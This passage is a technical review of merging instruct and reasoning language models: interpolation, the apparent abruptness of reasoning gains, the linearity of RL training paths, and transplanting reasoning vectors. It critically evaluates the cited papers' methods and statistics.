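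On the 4B pair, the reasoning model alone averaged 88.2% over the five benchmarks. The confidence method averaged 90.7% with 40% fewer tokens, and the trained method averaged 91.6% with 29% fewer. The more informative comparison is with a fixed λ of 0.7, which already gave 89.9% with 27% fewer tokens, so choosing λ per question added one or two points and saved some more tokens. Building each mix takes about five seconds, or under one if both models are already in memory. *QA-Merging* (2026) pursues the same goal without that step by using one fixed merged model, which should write a long chain of thought for hard queries and a short one for the rest.

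## Why is the change abrupt, and does it retrace training?

A mixed model's output can change abruptly even if the way it works changes gradually. Models choose tokens by probability, and as the weights change steadily, a token's probability can stay near zero along most of the line, then rise close to one over a small range of λ. Lan and colleagues instead think complex reasoning needs "a critical threshold of parameter adjustments", and they suggest that mixes resemble checkpoints from partway through training. Measurements from real training runs support that resemblance only loosely.

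### How a smooth change can look like a switch

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are serious candidates, the first token's score minus the second's equals the log-odds of the first, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, −4 means about 2%, and 4 means about 98%. So if the difference rises at a constant rate from well below 0 to well above it, the probability hardly changes at first, rises quickly in the middle, and then hardly changes again.

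The table below gives log-odds calculated for this report from the published marker rates that Wu and colleagues measured on IFEval.

| Qwen3 pair | λ | Marker rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.4 | 1.6% | −4.1 |
| 4B | 0.5 | 69.9% | 0.8 |
| 4B | 0.6 | 99.6% | 5.5 |
| 30B | 0.5 | 4.9% | −3.0 |
| 30B | 0.55 | 34.2% | −0.7 |
| 30B | 0.6 | 74.3% | 1.1 |

For the 4B pair, the marker rate jumps by 68 points and then by 30, but the log-odds rise almost linearly, by 5.0 and then 4.7. At that slope, going from a 5% to a 95% chance of the marker takes a change in λ of only 0.12. The response that closed its reasoning with a tool-call token at λ = 0.4 may be a case where two tokens had similar probabilities at the same position and the wrong one was slightly more likely.

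Three points are a weak test, and the fit is worse elsewhere. The 30B log-odds rise by 2.3 and then 1.7. Extending that line back to λ = 0.45 predicts a marker in about 0.5% of responses, or about 20 of 4,000, but Wu and colleagues report 0.0%. On the AIME, a straight line through the first two 4B points predicts that about 12 of the 1,920 responses at λ = 0.6 would lack the marker, but all of them had it.

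Some of this bending is expected, because a marker rate averages over many prompts. If prompts switch at different values of λ, the average rises less steeply in the middle than any single prompt, and more steeply near the ends. The 30B figures have roughly that shape. So a smooth change can produce most of the jump in the marker, but these rates can't rule out a real threshold inside the model. A better test would hold one piece of reasoning text fixed and record the marker's log-odds after it at every λ.

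### Why harder problems improve later

Accuracy has another source of apparent suddenness, because a long solution fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose a model's error rate per step falls steadily from 5% to 1% as λ goes from 0 to 1, and that it never corrects a mistake. The chance of a fully correct solution then depends heavily on the number of steps:

| λ | Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
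|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 66.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 73.7% | 21.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |

The 10-step problem gets half of its improvement by λ = 0.55, the 50-step problem by 0.72, and the 200-step problem by 0.91. Longer problems improve later and over a narrower range of λ, even though nothing in this example has a threshold. Lan and colleagues found the same order in their 30B mixes, where the gain came latest on the HMMT, their hardest contest. They compare this to "emergent abilities", which appear in language models at a certain amount of training compute, with harder tasks requiring more.

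Compounding explains the order better than the speed. Even the 200-step curve takes at least a tenth of the interpolation line to rise, while most of the 30B model's gain on the 2024 AIME came between 0.60 and 0.63. The toy model also leaves out self-correction, which is much of what a reasoning model learns. If the model makes fewer errors and catches a larger share of them as it moves towards the reasoning model, the two improvements multiply. For this pair, the switch to marked reasoning happens in roughly the same range and could make the rise even steeper.

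### When outputs do not blend evenly

Xia's bound on how far a mix can depart from an even blend of its endpoints rests on a short argument about curvature. As before, f is the model's output, θ₀ the weights at the start of the line, δ the weight difference and α its share in the mix. Let ∇f be the slope of f at θ₀ and H its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes. The output of the mix is approximately

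f(θ₀ + αδ) ≈ f(θ₀) + α∇f·δ + ½α²δᵀHδ

An even blend of the two endpoint outputs is approximately

(1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + α∇f·δ + ½αδᵀHδ

The two lines differ only in the last term, which has α² in one and α in the other. Subtracting them leaves a gap of ½α(1 − α)|δᵀHδ|, and replacing the curvature with its greatest value along the line between the checkpoints gives the bound. For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and outputs θ². If the weight goes from 1 to 3, δ is 2 and the second derivative is 2. The halfway model outputs 4, while the endpoint outputs, 1 and 9, average 5. The formula gives the same gap, ½ × ½ × ½ × 2² × 2 = 1. Xia's proof drops the higher-order terms because each layer's change is small, but the inequality is a standard result about straight-line approximation and holds without that step.

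The evidence that this curvature spoils real mixes is weaker than the mathematics. Xia fed random token sequences to the models, applied half of one layer's weight change, and measured how far the output was from the halfway point, as a fraction of the full change. The average was 0.240 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.171 at 7 billion, with the largest values in the early layers. These scores had a correlation of 0.972 with merging error, but the paper defines merging error as the same deviation that the scores measure, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. It is also unclear which models Xia measured. The text attributes a spike in the 7B scores to distillation from R1, but the caption names Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, neither of which is a reasoning model.

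One of Xia's ablations also conflicts with the theory. The bound implies that layers should be ranked by curvature multiplied by the squared size of the weight change. At 1.5B, ranking them by estimated curvature alone scored 82.4% on MATH-500, against 74.9% for the product. Xia argues that the changes at this size are about equally large in every layer, so the second factor adds little information. That would explain similar scores better than it explains a drop of 7.5 points.

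The bound is too loose to be informative for a switch like the one in the marker rate. If the marker's probability f follows an S-curve as steep as the one for the 4B pair, the bound allows a deviation of about 28 at the midpoint, although probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Xia is still right that outputs need not change in proportion to λ, but this is compatible with smooth internal change, as the log-odds example shows.

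### Do mixes resemble half-trained models?

Lan and colleagues propose that mixing an instruct model with a reasoning model approximates taking a checkpoint partway through a training run that turns the first into the second. This would explain why reasoning emerges as the mix shifts towards the reasoning model, as it does during training, and why the mixes work, as checkpoints from a stable training run do. Some mixes would beat the reasoning model because it was "over-trained" for these benchmarks, so that its accuracy had levelled off while its answers kept getting longer. Moving back towards the instruct model would undo this wasteful last part of training.

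They acknowledge that the developers trained the actual models another way, and that the hypothesis has no rigorous mathematical foundation. The first admission matters more because, if the instruct and reasoning models branched from a common ancestor, the halfway mix is that ancestor plus half of each branch's weight change, and neither training run went through that point. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model may descend from the older hybrid Qwen3-4B, but its weights are almost as far from the hybrid's as from the pretrained base's.

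If training moved the weights in a straight line, interpolating between the first and last checkpoints would reproduce every checkpoint in between exactly. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true if the path is curved, because mixes might behave like half-trained models without sharing their weights. Testing either version requires a training run with saved intermediate checkpoints.

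### How straight is the path of reinforcement learning?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the course of training and measured R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. Across 12 reinforcement-learning runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median weight had an R² between 0.73 and 0.87. A number that wanders at random with no trend has an average R² of roughly 0.44 against time, so most weights in these runs drifted steadily in one direction.

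A comparison run with SFT had a median of only 0.43. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that linearity is characteristic of RLVR, but the SFT run used a different model, different data and a learning rate a hundred to a thousand times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Their other controls are more convincing. The weights stayed close to linear when they raised the learning rate tenfold or replaced the usual optimiser (AdamW, which smooths successive updates) with a plainer one.

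They also made the kind of measurement that would settle the question about the marker. They had the starting model write 64 solutions to each 2024 AIME problem, kept that text fixed, and recorded the log-probability each later checkpoint gave every token. These log-probabilities changed almost as linearly as the weights, with medians between 0.73 and 0.84. In the examples they print, the log-probabilities of "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while those of "alternatively" fell. Those of tokens in arithmetic mostly stayed the same. For an unlikely token, log-probability and log-odds are nearly equal, so a steady rise in either means that the token stays rare for a long time, then becomes common quite fast. Training and interpolation may well be alike in this respect.

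The pattern also suggests that RLVR affected when these models reconsider a step more than how they calculate. But at least 10 of the 12 runs started from models that already had reasoning training, mostly by distillation from R1, and these models already wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning began. Wang and colleagues meant one run to show that linearity does not depend on earlier SFT, but they list its starting model as Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's name for the post-trained hybrid rather than the pretrained base.

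Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noise. RLVR rewards or penalises every token in an answer according to whether the final result is correct, so it often penalises good steps and rewards bad ones. Rare patterns get lost in this noise, and only frequent ones add up over many updates. When they randomly flipped the sign of the training signal for some tokens in SFT, the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, but it fell again with too much noise.

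They also give a derivation for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. It assumes "lazy training", in which the gradient for any given response hardly changes as the model trains. The overall gradient is then close to

√(p/(1 − p)) · v

where p is the share of answers that are correct and v is the average gradient of the starting model's own successful answers. The direction v is fixed, and the multiplier only goes from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 20% to 80%, so the weights move in a nearly straight line. The assumption does a lot of the work here, since it already confines the model to a region where its behaviour is almost linear. Still, the formula makes clear what such training would amplify. A problem that the starting model never solves contributes nothing to v.

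Wang and colleagues conclude that their findings support the view that RLVR brings out existing abilities. A straight path alone is weak evidence for that, because a model could also develop new abilities by moving steadily in one direction. The evidence also applies only to short-range changes. Xia's bound grows with the square of the distance between two models, so outputs should blend more evenly over a light round of reinforcement learning than over a full distillation.

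### Predicting a checkpoint without training it

If the path is straight enough, a researcher can stop training early and extend the line, which is the scaling operation with α above 1. Wang and colleagues did this with a run that started from a 1.5B distilled model. When they extended the change over the first 300 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose until a predicted step of about 900, then fell. They got further by alternating 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones, which reached 38% after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps with a more cautious schedule, and ordinary training needed 1.6 times as many.

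Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this question more cleanly in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, because they started from pretrained models. They trained three models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, and saved every checkpoint. For each weight matrix, they listed the changes since the start, one row per checkpoint, and used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best summarises the path. This direction describes change over time, so it differs from the largest component of one weight-difference matrix. They then measured how far the matrix had moved in that direction at each step, fitted a straight line to those distances, and extended it to step 500. The method, RELEX, used only the first 15% of training for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest.

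| Starting model | MATH: start | MATH: full RLVR | MATH: RELEX | Six-benchmark average: full RLVR | Six-benchmark average: RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 47.1% | 46.2% |

The extrapolation contributed less than the table suggests, because with a 75-step window the checkpoint predicted for step 100 already had between 67% and 84% of the full run's gain on MATH. Accuracy therefore rose early and levelled off, while the Qwen3-4B instruct–reasoning mixes had only 17% of their AIME gain at λ = 0.2. This difference doesn't clearly count against the training-path hypothesis, because the starting models and the tests also differ. Yang and colleagues' mixes of a pretrained base with its distilled version improved early too, with 73% of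 the gain on MATH-500 by λ = 0.3. The shape of the curve seems to depend at least as much on the starting model and the difficulty of the test as on whether the intermediate models come from mixing or from training.

The predicted weights end up far from the real ones. Wei and colleagues compared the predicted and true weight changes for the 1.5B model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, while the predicted change grew from 1.26 to 2.70 times the size of the true one. Multiplying 2.70 by 0.35 gives 0.95, so at step 500 the predicted change moves about the right distance in the true direction but also has a perpendicular error about 2.5 times the size of the true change. The predicted and real models still score the same on MATH.

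These figures are close to what a path with no trend would produce. If every training step moved the weights in an independent random direction in a space with millions of dimensions, the same procedure with a 75-step window would give cosine similarities of about 0.78 at step 100 and 0.35 at step 500, and size ratios of about 1.2 and 2.5. One direction would still dominate the path, and progress along it would still look nearly linear. (This comparison is also a new calculation.) The near-perfect linear fits that Wei and colleagues found (R² above 0.98 for most matrices) are therefore much weaker evidence of a straight path than they appear.

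Random movement can't explain the accuracy, though. The most plausible account is that training combines a small, consistent trend with much more noise, which hardly affects the answers. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the dominant direction of training. Extending the line enlarges both the trend and the noise, and accuracy drops once the noise is too large. Extrapolated from a 50-step window, the 8B model scored 84.7% on MATH at predicted step 500 and 22.7% at step 1,000. A longer window doesn't always help, since the 4B model scored 50.9% at step 1,000 with a 125-step window and 78.3% with a 50-step window.

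Models with very different weights can behave almost identically on a benchmark, so a mix's matching the accuracy of a hypothetical half-trained model is only weak evidence that training would have passed through a similar model.

### Mixing early and late checkpoints

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They mixed two checkpoints from the same run, so they could compare the result with the checkpoints in between. They fine-tuned small models, mainly Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then declined as the models settled on a single line of reasoning for each problem, whether right or wrong.

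A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, the first model solves 93.75% of problems on average and the second still solves 50%. Dang and colleagues express this as a bound. If m is the average success rate across problems and s² is its variance from problem to problem, then for k of 2 or more

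average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((1 − m)² + s²)^(k/2)

For the two models in the example, the bounds at k = 4 are 93.75% and 75%. Raising the average success rate or making success more even across problems raises the bound. Longer SFT raised the average but made success less even.

Averaging the weights of a late checkpoint with those from the end of the first training pass produced a model with a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Neither stopping training early nor sampling at a higher temperature achieved this, and the higher temperature made answers more varied but less accurate. In the Gemma runs on GSM8K, no single checkpoint at any tested temperature reached the pass@k of the final averaged model. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model than from either an early or a late checkpoint.

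This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mixing returns a model to an earlier stage of training, because none of the earlier stages combined the two strengths. It also suggests another explanation for the early rise in pass@64 in Wu and colleagues' sweep, before the thinking marker appeared. Some of that gain may come from averaging two models that fail on different problems, without any new reasoning ability. The result may not carry over fully to larger reasoning models. Dang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions written by R1, and its pass@k kept rising, only more slowly. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and fifth passes still improved both measures on the 2024 AIME.

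A mix of two models can outperform both, even when the two share no training path. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from separate random starts, reordered the neurons of one to match the other, and mixed a small share of the reordered model into the other. With a share of 10%, ResNet-20 models 16 times wider than usual gained 0.18 percentage points of accuracy on average. Moving the same distance in a random direction gained nothing, so the benefit depended on the other model having learned something. The gain can't come from returning to an earlier checkpoint, because neither network had been near the other during training.

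That gain is about as large as the 0.1 points by which the best 4B instruct–reasoning mix beat its reasoning parent on the AIME. Over-training is not needed to explain such a small difference. It remains plausible, though, that late training mainly made the answers longer, which would explain the 23% saving in tokens.

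## How much reasoning moves with the weight difference?

In the best-documented transplant, adding a reasoning model's weight difference to a separately trained instruct model closed almost 90% of the gap between the two. Several other experiments had similar results, but they involved smaller gains, looser grading, or a skill other than long reasoning. Transplants can fail completely when the donor and recipient come from different phases of the same pretraining run.

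### From Nemotron-Nano to Tülu 3

*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (Horoi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studies transfer between two models derived from Meta's pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Meta trained the pretrained model into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Nvidia trained further into Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model. The research institute AI2 trained the same pretrained model into its own instruct model, Tülu 3. Horoi and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano and added the difference to Tülu 3 without scaling it. They ran each model eight times on six difficult tests, mostly of mathematics.

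| Test | Tülu 3 | Plain transplant | Transplant after weight alignment | Nemotron-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| Minerva-MATH | 15.4% | 42.3% | 42.5% | 53.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 16.1% | 58.8% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 24.7% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 55.9% | 61.2% | 58.4% |
| TheoremQA | 23.6% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 54.2% |
| Mean of the six | 20.7% | 62.8% | 64.0% | 68.5% |

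The plain transplant gains 42.1 points of a possible 47.8, a recovery fraction of 88%. The fraction is lowest on Minerva-MATH, at 70%, and above 90% on the three sets of competition problems below it in the table. Horoi and colleagues didn't test a random vector of the same size, but the omission hardly matters, because a random change to the weights would not raise a model's AIME score from 5% to 56%. A tidier answer format would not explain that gain either.

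The means in the table differ from the averages that Horoi and colleagues print (29.3%, 63.3%, 64.4% and 69.7%), which would give recovery fractions of 84% and 87%. Their averages may include a seventh test that they left out of the table. To produce those averages, Tülu 3 would have to have scored about 81% on that test, Nemotron-Nano about 77%, and all the transplanted versions about 67%. If so, the transplant lowered Tülu 3's score on a test it already did well on.

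The transplant gave Tülu 3 most of Nemotron-Nano's mathematical reasoning but lowered its average score on five tests of other abilities from 46.4% to 39.0%. The largest drop was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

The result counts against the idea that reasoning training builds mechanisms that depend too heavily on the donor's other weights to work in another model. Nvidia trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet the resulting weight change also works in a model that AI2 tuned independently. However, the two recipient models are closely related, and the same sum can also be read as Nemotron-Nano plus the difference between two instruct models.

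### Lining up the models first

Horoi and colleagues' main proposal was to align Tülu 3 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before adding the weight difference. Alignment changes a model's weights to resemble another model's more closely while, ideally, leaving its outputs unchanged. They did this in three steps, using the freedom the architecture allows in choosing the weights.

They first matched neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In Llama models, each of these layers multiplies its input by two matrices, passes one result through a smooth function, multiplies the two results together neuron by neuron, and uses a third matrix to produce the output. As in simpler networks, the order of the neurons doesn't matter as long as all three matrices follow it. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing, finds the order that brings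 one model's matrices closest to the other's.

They then rotated the attention heads. An attention head decides how much one token should draw on another by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from the first and a "key" vector from the second. Turning both vectors by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. A quarter turn makes them (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is still 5. In Llama 3.1 several query heads share one key head, so a single rotation R has to serve the whole group. The best one is

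R = UVᵀ

where U and V come from the singular value decomposition of the sum of W₁W₂ᵀ over the group's query and key matrices, with W₁ from the reference model and W₂ from the model being aligned. A similar calculation gives a rotation for the matrices that carry information out of the head.

The last step was rescaling. Multiplying the query by a number and dividing the key by the same number also preserves the dot product. With a factor of 2, the example becomes (2, 4) and (1.5, 0.5), which still gives 5. Horoi and colleagues chose the factor that brings the query and key matrices closest to the reference model's.

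The rotation step is not exact for queries and keys in Llama models. These models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before comparing them, and an arbitrary extra rotation interferes with this. Horoi and colleagues don't discuss the problem. It probably did little damage here because the two models were already so similar that the extra rotations would have been slight.

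The models' similarity is clearest in the first step, where matching the weights left every neuron in place, as expected for models with the same pretrained ancestor. Most of the benefit came from rotation. Rotations alone, computed from the models' activity on sample prompts instead of from their weights, gave a mean score of 64.0% across the six tests, the same as the full weight alignment.

That is a gain of 1.3 points over the plain transplant (1.1 in the printed averages). The standard errors that Horoi and colleagues report for each test combine to an uncertainty of about 0.4 points, so run-to-run variation would not easily explain the gain. But most of it comes from a 5.3-point gain on the small AIME set. Without the AIME, the average gain is 0.5 points with an uncertainty about as large, and alignment lowered the OlympiadBench score by 1.3 points. The full activity-based alignment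 gained only 0.4 points. Alignment may help a little, but nearly all of the transfer happened without it.

This kind of rotation could matter more for models that have less in common. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses it to move weight differences between models of different widths, by matching their effects on the models' internal activity instead of copying the numbers.

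### A vector from reinforcement learning

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds. They took two published versions of Qwen2.5, one trained with SFT and the other with GRPO, both on the training problems of GSM8K. They subtracted the SFT model's weights from the GRPO model's and added the difference, which they call a reasoning vector, to Qwen2.5-Instruct. They did this at two model sizes and tested the new models with and without the instruction "Think step by step".

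| Size and test | Recipient | With vector | With vector and instruction | GRPO donor, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 1.5B, HumanEval (short programs) | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| 1.5B, BigBenchHard (logic and similar tasks) | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% | 57.3% |
| 7B, HumanEval | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
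| 7B, BigBenchHard | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 28.2% |

At 1.5B parameters, subtracting the vector instead of adding it cut GSM8K accuracy to 33.4%. Adding it at full strength worked best; accuracy was 47.2% at half strength and 48.1% at 1.5 times full strength. Zbeeb and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a modular component that can be moved between models.

The evidence is much too weak to support that conclusion. Each score comes from a single run on the 1,319 GSM8K problems. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.6 points that the vector alone added. The main gain of 4.9 points also includes the effect of the instruction, which Zbeeb and colleagues never gave to the unmodified recipient. The baseline is uncertain too, since they list it as 45.1% in one table and 45.7% in another.

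The subtraction test is less informative than it looks, because many changes of that size might damage a model. Ilharco and colleagues controlled for this with a random vector of the same magnitude, but Zbeeb and colleagues did not.

The recipients' scores are also suspiciously low. In *RCP-Merging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 69.4% on GSM8K for the base Qwen2.5-7B. Zbeeb and colleagues report 55.3% for the instruct version, 14 points lower, although it should be better at school mathematics. Their prompts or answer-extraction method probably caused many correct solutions to be marked wrong. A small change to the weights could then raise the score just by making the answers easier to extract.

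The BigBenchHard results point the same way. Zbeeb and colleagues used five equally sized tasks from it. Two offer seven choices per question and one offers four, so a model that guessed randomly on those three and got everything else wrong would average about 11% over all five. The 1.5B recipient scored below that, at 6.7%, which suggests that many of its answers were in a form the grader couldn't read. The jump to 16.9%, their most striking result, may come mostly from fixing this problem. They mention in an appendix that the outputs were formatted more consistently after the addition.

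They also tested altered versions of GSM8K, with larger numbers, irrelevant text or shuffled sentences, and the vector alone still added 2.6 to 3.7 points. They take this as evidence of better reasoning, but the altered problems presumably require the same answer format as the originals, so a formatting gain would carry over too. The sample solutions in the appendix don't resolve this either. In the one presented as correct, the model takes a fraction of 360 people instead of the 240 who failed the second stage.

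HumanEval presents a different problem. The GRPO donor does worse on it than the recipient at both model sizes, so whatever the vector added there was not a skill in which the donor was ahead.

### Did the donor's reinforcement learning follow SFT?

What the vector contains depends on how the two donors are related, and Zbeeb and colleagues describe that relationship inconsistently. In their experimental section, they describe the GRPO model as "further trained" on the same data, which suggests that it started from the SFT model. In their abstract, they present the two as separate models with a common starting point. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, interpret the two models as trained in parallel from one base.

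If GRPO came second, the vector is the change that reinforcement learning made. If the two ran in parallel from a checkpoint θ₀, then

θ_GRPO − θ_SFT = (θ_GRPO − θ₀) − (θ_SFT − θ₀)

and adding the vector also subtracts everything that SFT did. Fine-tuning an already capable model on GSM8K's short solutions could make it worse at step-by-step work, in which case removing the SFT change might help on its own. The subtraction test would be ambiguous too. It would add the SFT change while removing the GRPO one, and either could account for the drop to 33.4%.

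### Adding a skill after new facts

Tang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by training in sequence. Their method, Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), first uses SFT to make the model memorise a set of source documents, then applies reinforcement learning on questions about those documents. The skill vector is the weights after reinforcement learning minus the weights after SFT. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on different documents and add the vector to it, without any reinforcement learning on the new documents.

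On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model had to memorise a passage and then answer without seeing it. SFT on the passage and on model-written implications of it gave 39.7% accuracy, and adding the vector raised this to 56.9%. For tool use, Tang and colleagues took the vector from film-related tools and added it to models that had memorised tools in 20 other categories. The average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved.

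The most useful comparison is with reinforcement learning on the target documents themselves. On ten long documents from the LooGLE benchmark, SFT alone scored 32.9%, the transplant 44.6%, and 100 steps of direct reinforcement learning 46.2%. The transplant therefore achieved 88% of the gain over SFT that came from direct training, which took an hour and a half per document. This fraction compares the transplant with training the recipient directly, whereas the usual recovery fraction compares it with the donor.

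Part of the vector is specific to the source material. When Tang and colleagues extracted it from 100 passages in a single round, the SQuAD score was 49.9%. The score was 56.9% when they split the same passages into two rounds and started the second round's reinforcement learning from the first round's skill vector. They attribute the improvement to the changing content, which makes the vector retain less about any one set of facts. But with 200 target documents instead of one passage, the two versions scored almost the same.

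It also mattered when the vector was added. Adding it before SFT on the target documents gave 36.5% on LooGLE, compared with 44.6% when it was added afterward. The later fine-tuning seems to have undone much of the transplanted skill, or at least changed the model in ways that no longer suited the vector.

Tang and colleagues found that the SFT and reinforcement-learning changes were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity close to zero) in almost every layer, and they argue that this lets facts and skills coexist. Unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence of what the two changes do. Their control, in which two separate SFT changes were clearly correlated, is more informative. The successful additions are better evidence than the angles that facts and skills can coexist.

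PaST shows that a skill learned by reinforcement learning can work on facts it was not trained with. But the skill is recalling and using memorised material, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers during the question-answering training. The recipient also differs from the donor's starting point only by light fine-tuning. PaST is therefore less direct evidence about long mathematical reasoning than the Tülu 3 result.

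### Medical and financial models

Specialised models are an obvious use for transplants, because few developers in medicine or finance can afford to train a reasoning model. Yang, Wang and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-7B with Meditron3, which is a medical model built on it, and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Simply adding both weight differences to Qwen2.5-7B, with the usual scaling, produced a model that solved none of the 2024 AIME problems and scored 21.3% on HumanEval, less than half of Qwen2.5-7B's score. *ReasonAny* (2026) also describes collapses when existing methods merge reasoning into safety-trained, medical and financial models.

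The size of the weight difference may be part of the reason. DeepSeek's 7B model descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so subtracting the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B leaves the effects of the extra mathematical pretraining as well as the distillation. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) addresses the same kind of mixture in vision-language models by separating the reinforcement-learning change from earlier changes.

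RCP-Merging, the method that Yang, Wang and colleagues propose, filters the medical changes one weight at a time. It estimates from a few medical examples how much the model's loss depends on each weight. It then adds a penalty for moving that weight away from its value in the reasoning model, and the penalty is larger where examples of reasoning show the weight to be important. A medical change goes in only if the total is negative for most of the medical examples. With θ_B as the pretrained model, θ_D as the medical model, θ_R as the reasoning model and M as the filter (1 for an accepted change, 0 for a rejected one), the merged model is

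θ_B + (θ_R − θ_B) + λM(θ_D − θ_B) = θ_R + λM(θ_D − θ_B)

where λ is here the strength of the medical change. (As printed, both parts of the total are absolute values, so it could never be negative and the filter would reject everything. The actual code presumably keeps the sign of the first part.)

The right-hand side of the equation keeps the whole reasoning model and adds part of the medical training to it. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe their method the other way round, as giving a specialist the ability to reason.

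| Test | Medical model | Reasoning model | RCP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 81.5% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 2.2% | 29.8% | 18.4% |
| PubMedQA | 51.0% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| MedQA | 53.5% | 30.2% | 54.1% |

The merged model matches or slightly beats the specialist on medical questions. On the AIME, it closes 59% of the gap between the specialist and the reasoning model. Because the method keeps all of θ_R and adds medical changes to it, that figure is better understood as the share of the reasoning model's lead over the specialist that remained after the additions. The rest of the lead was lost, so the additions weakened the reasoning model's hardest skill even with θ_R kept in full.

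The financial version's results are similar, with 59.2% on a test of financial questions (58.7% for the specialist) and 82.0% on GSM8K. Its programming scores are unreliable. For eight of the eleven merging methods, the medical and financial tables list the same HumanEval score to the decimal, although the merged models contain different specialists. At least one column probably contains copied figures.

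### Across languages

A reasoning model can be strong in mathematics but often fail to answer in the user's language. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) compares DeepSeek's distilled 70B model with Typhoon2, a Thai model of the same size. The DeepSeek model scored 40.0% on the AIME in Thai, while Typhoon2 scored 3.3%. On a language test, however, only 19.0% of the DeepSeek model's responses were in the right language, compared with 98.8% of Typhoon2's.

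Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, tried a direct transplant. Their donor was s1-32B, a model that learned to reason by SFT on just 1,000 worked examples. They subtracted the Qwen 32B model it came from and added the difference to EZO, a Japanese model built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These are the numbers of 2024 AIME problems, out of 30, that each version solved:

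| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| EZO, unmodified | 4 | 7 |
| EZO with a quarter of the difference | 6 | 8 |
| EZO with half | 7 | 13 |
| EZO with three quarters | 10 | 15 |
| EZO with all of it | 10 | 16 |
| s1-32B (donor) | 9 | 14 |

The recovery fractions are 120% in Japanese and 129% in English, but the advantage over the donor is only one or two problems in a single run, which is too small to mean anything. Scores also improve steadily as the share of the weight difference grows. This trend is harder to dismiss, and it appears in both languages even though the reasoning examples were not chosen for Japanese.

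The grading is a bigger problem than the sample size. Oguchi and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a long chain of thought contains many numbers, so a model that writes more can score more by accident. This would inflate the scores of both the donor and the transplanted models, so the recovery fraction might not be far wrong, but the absolute gains are probably too high.

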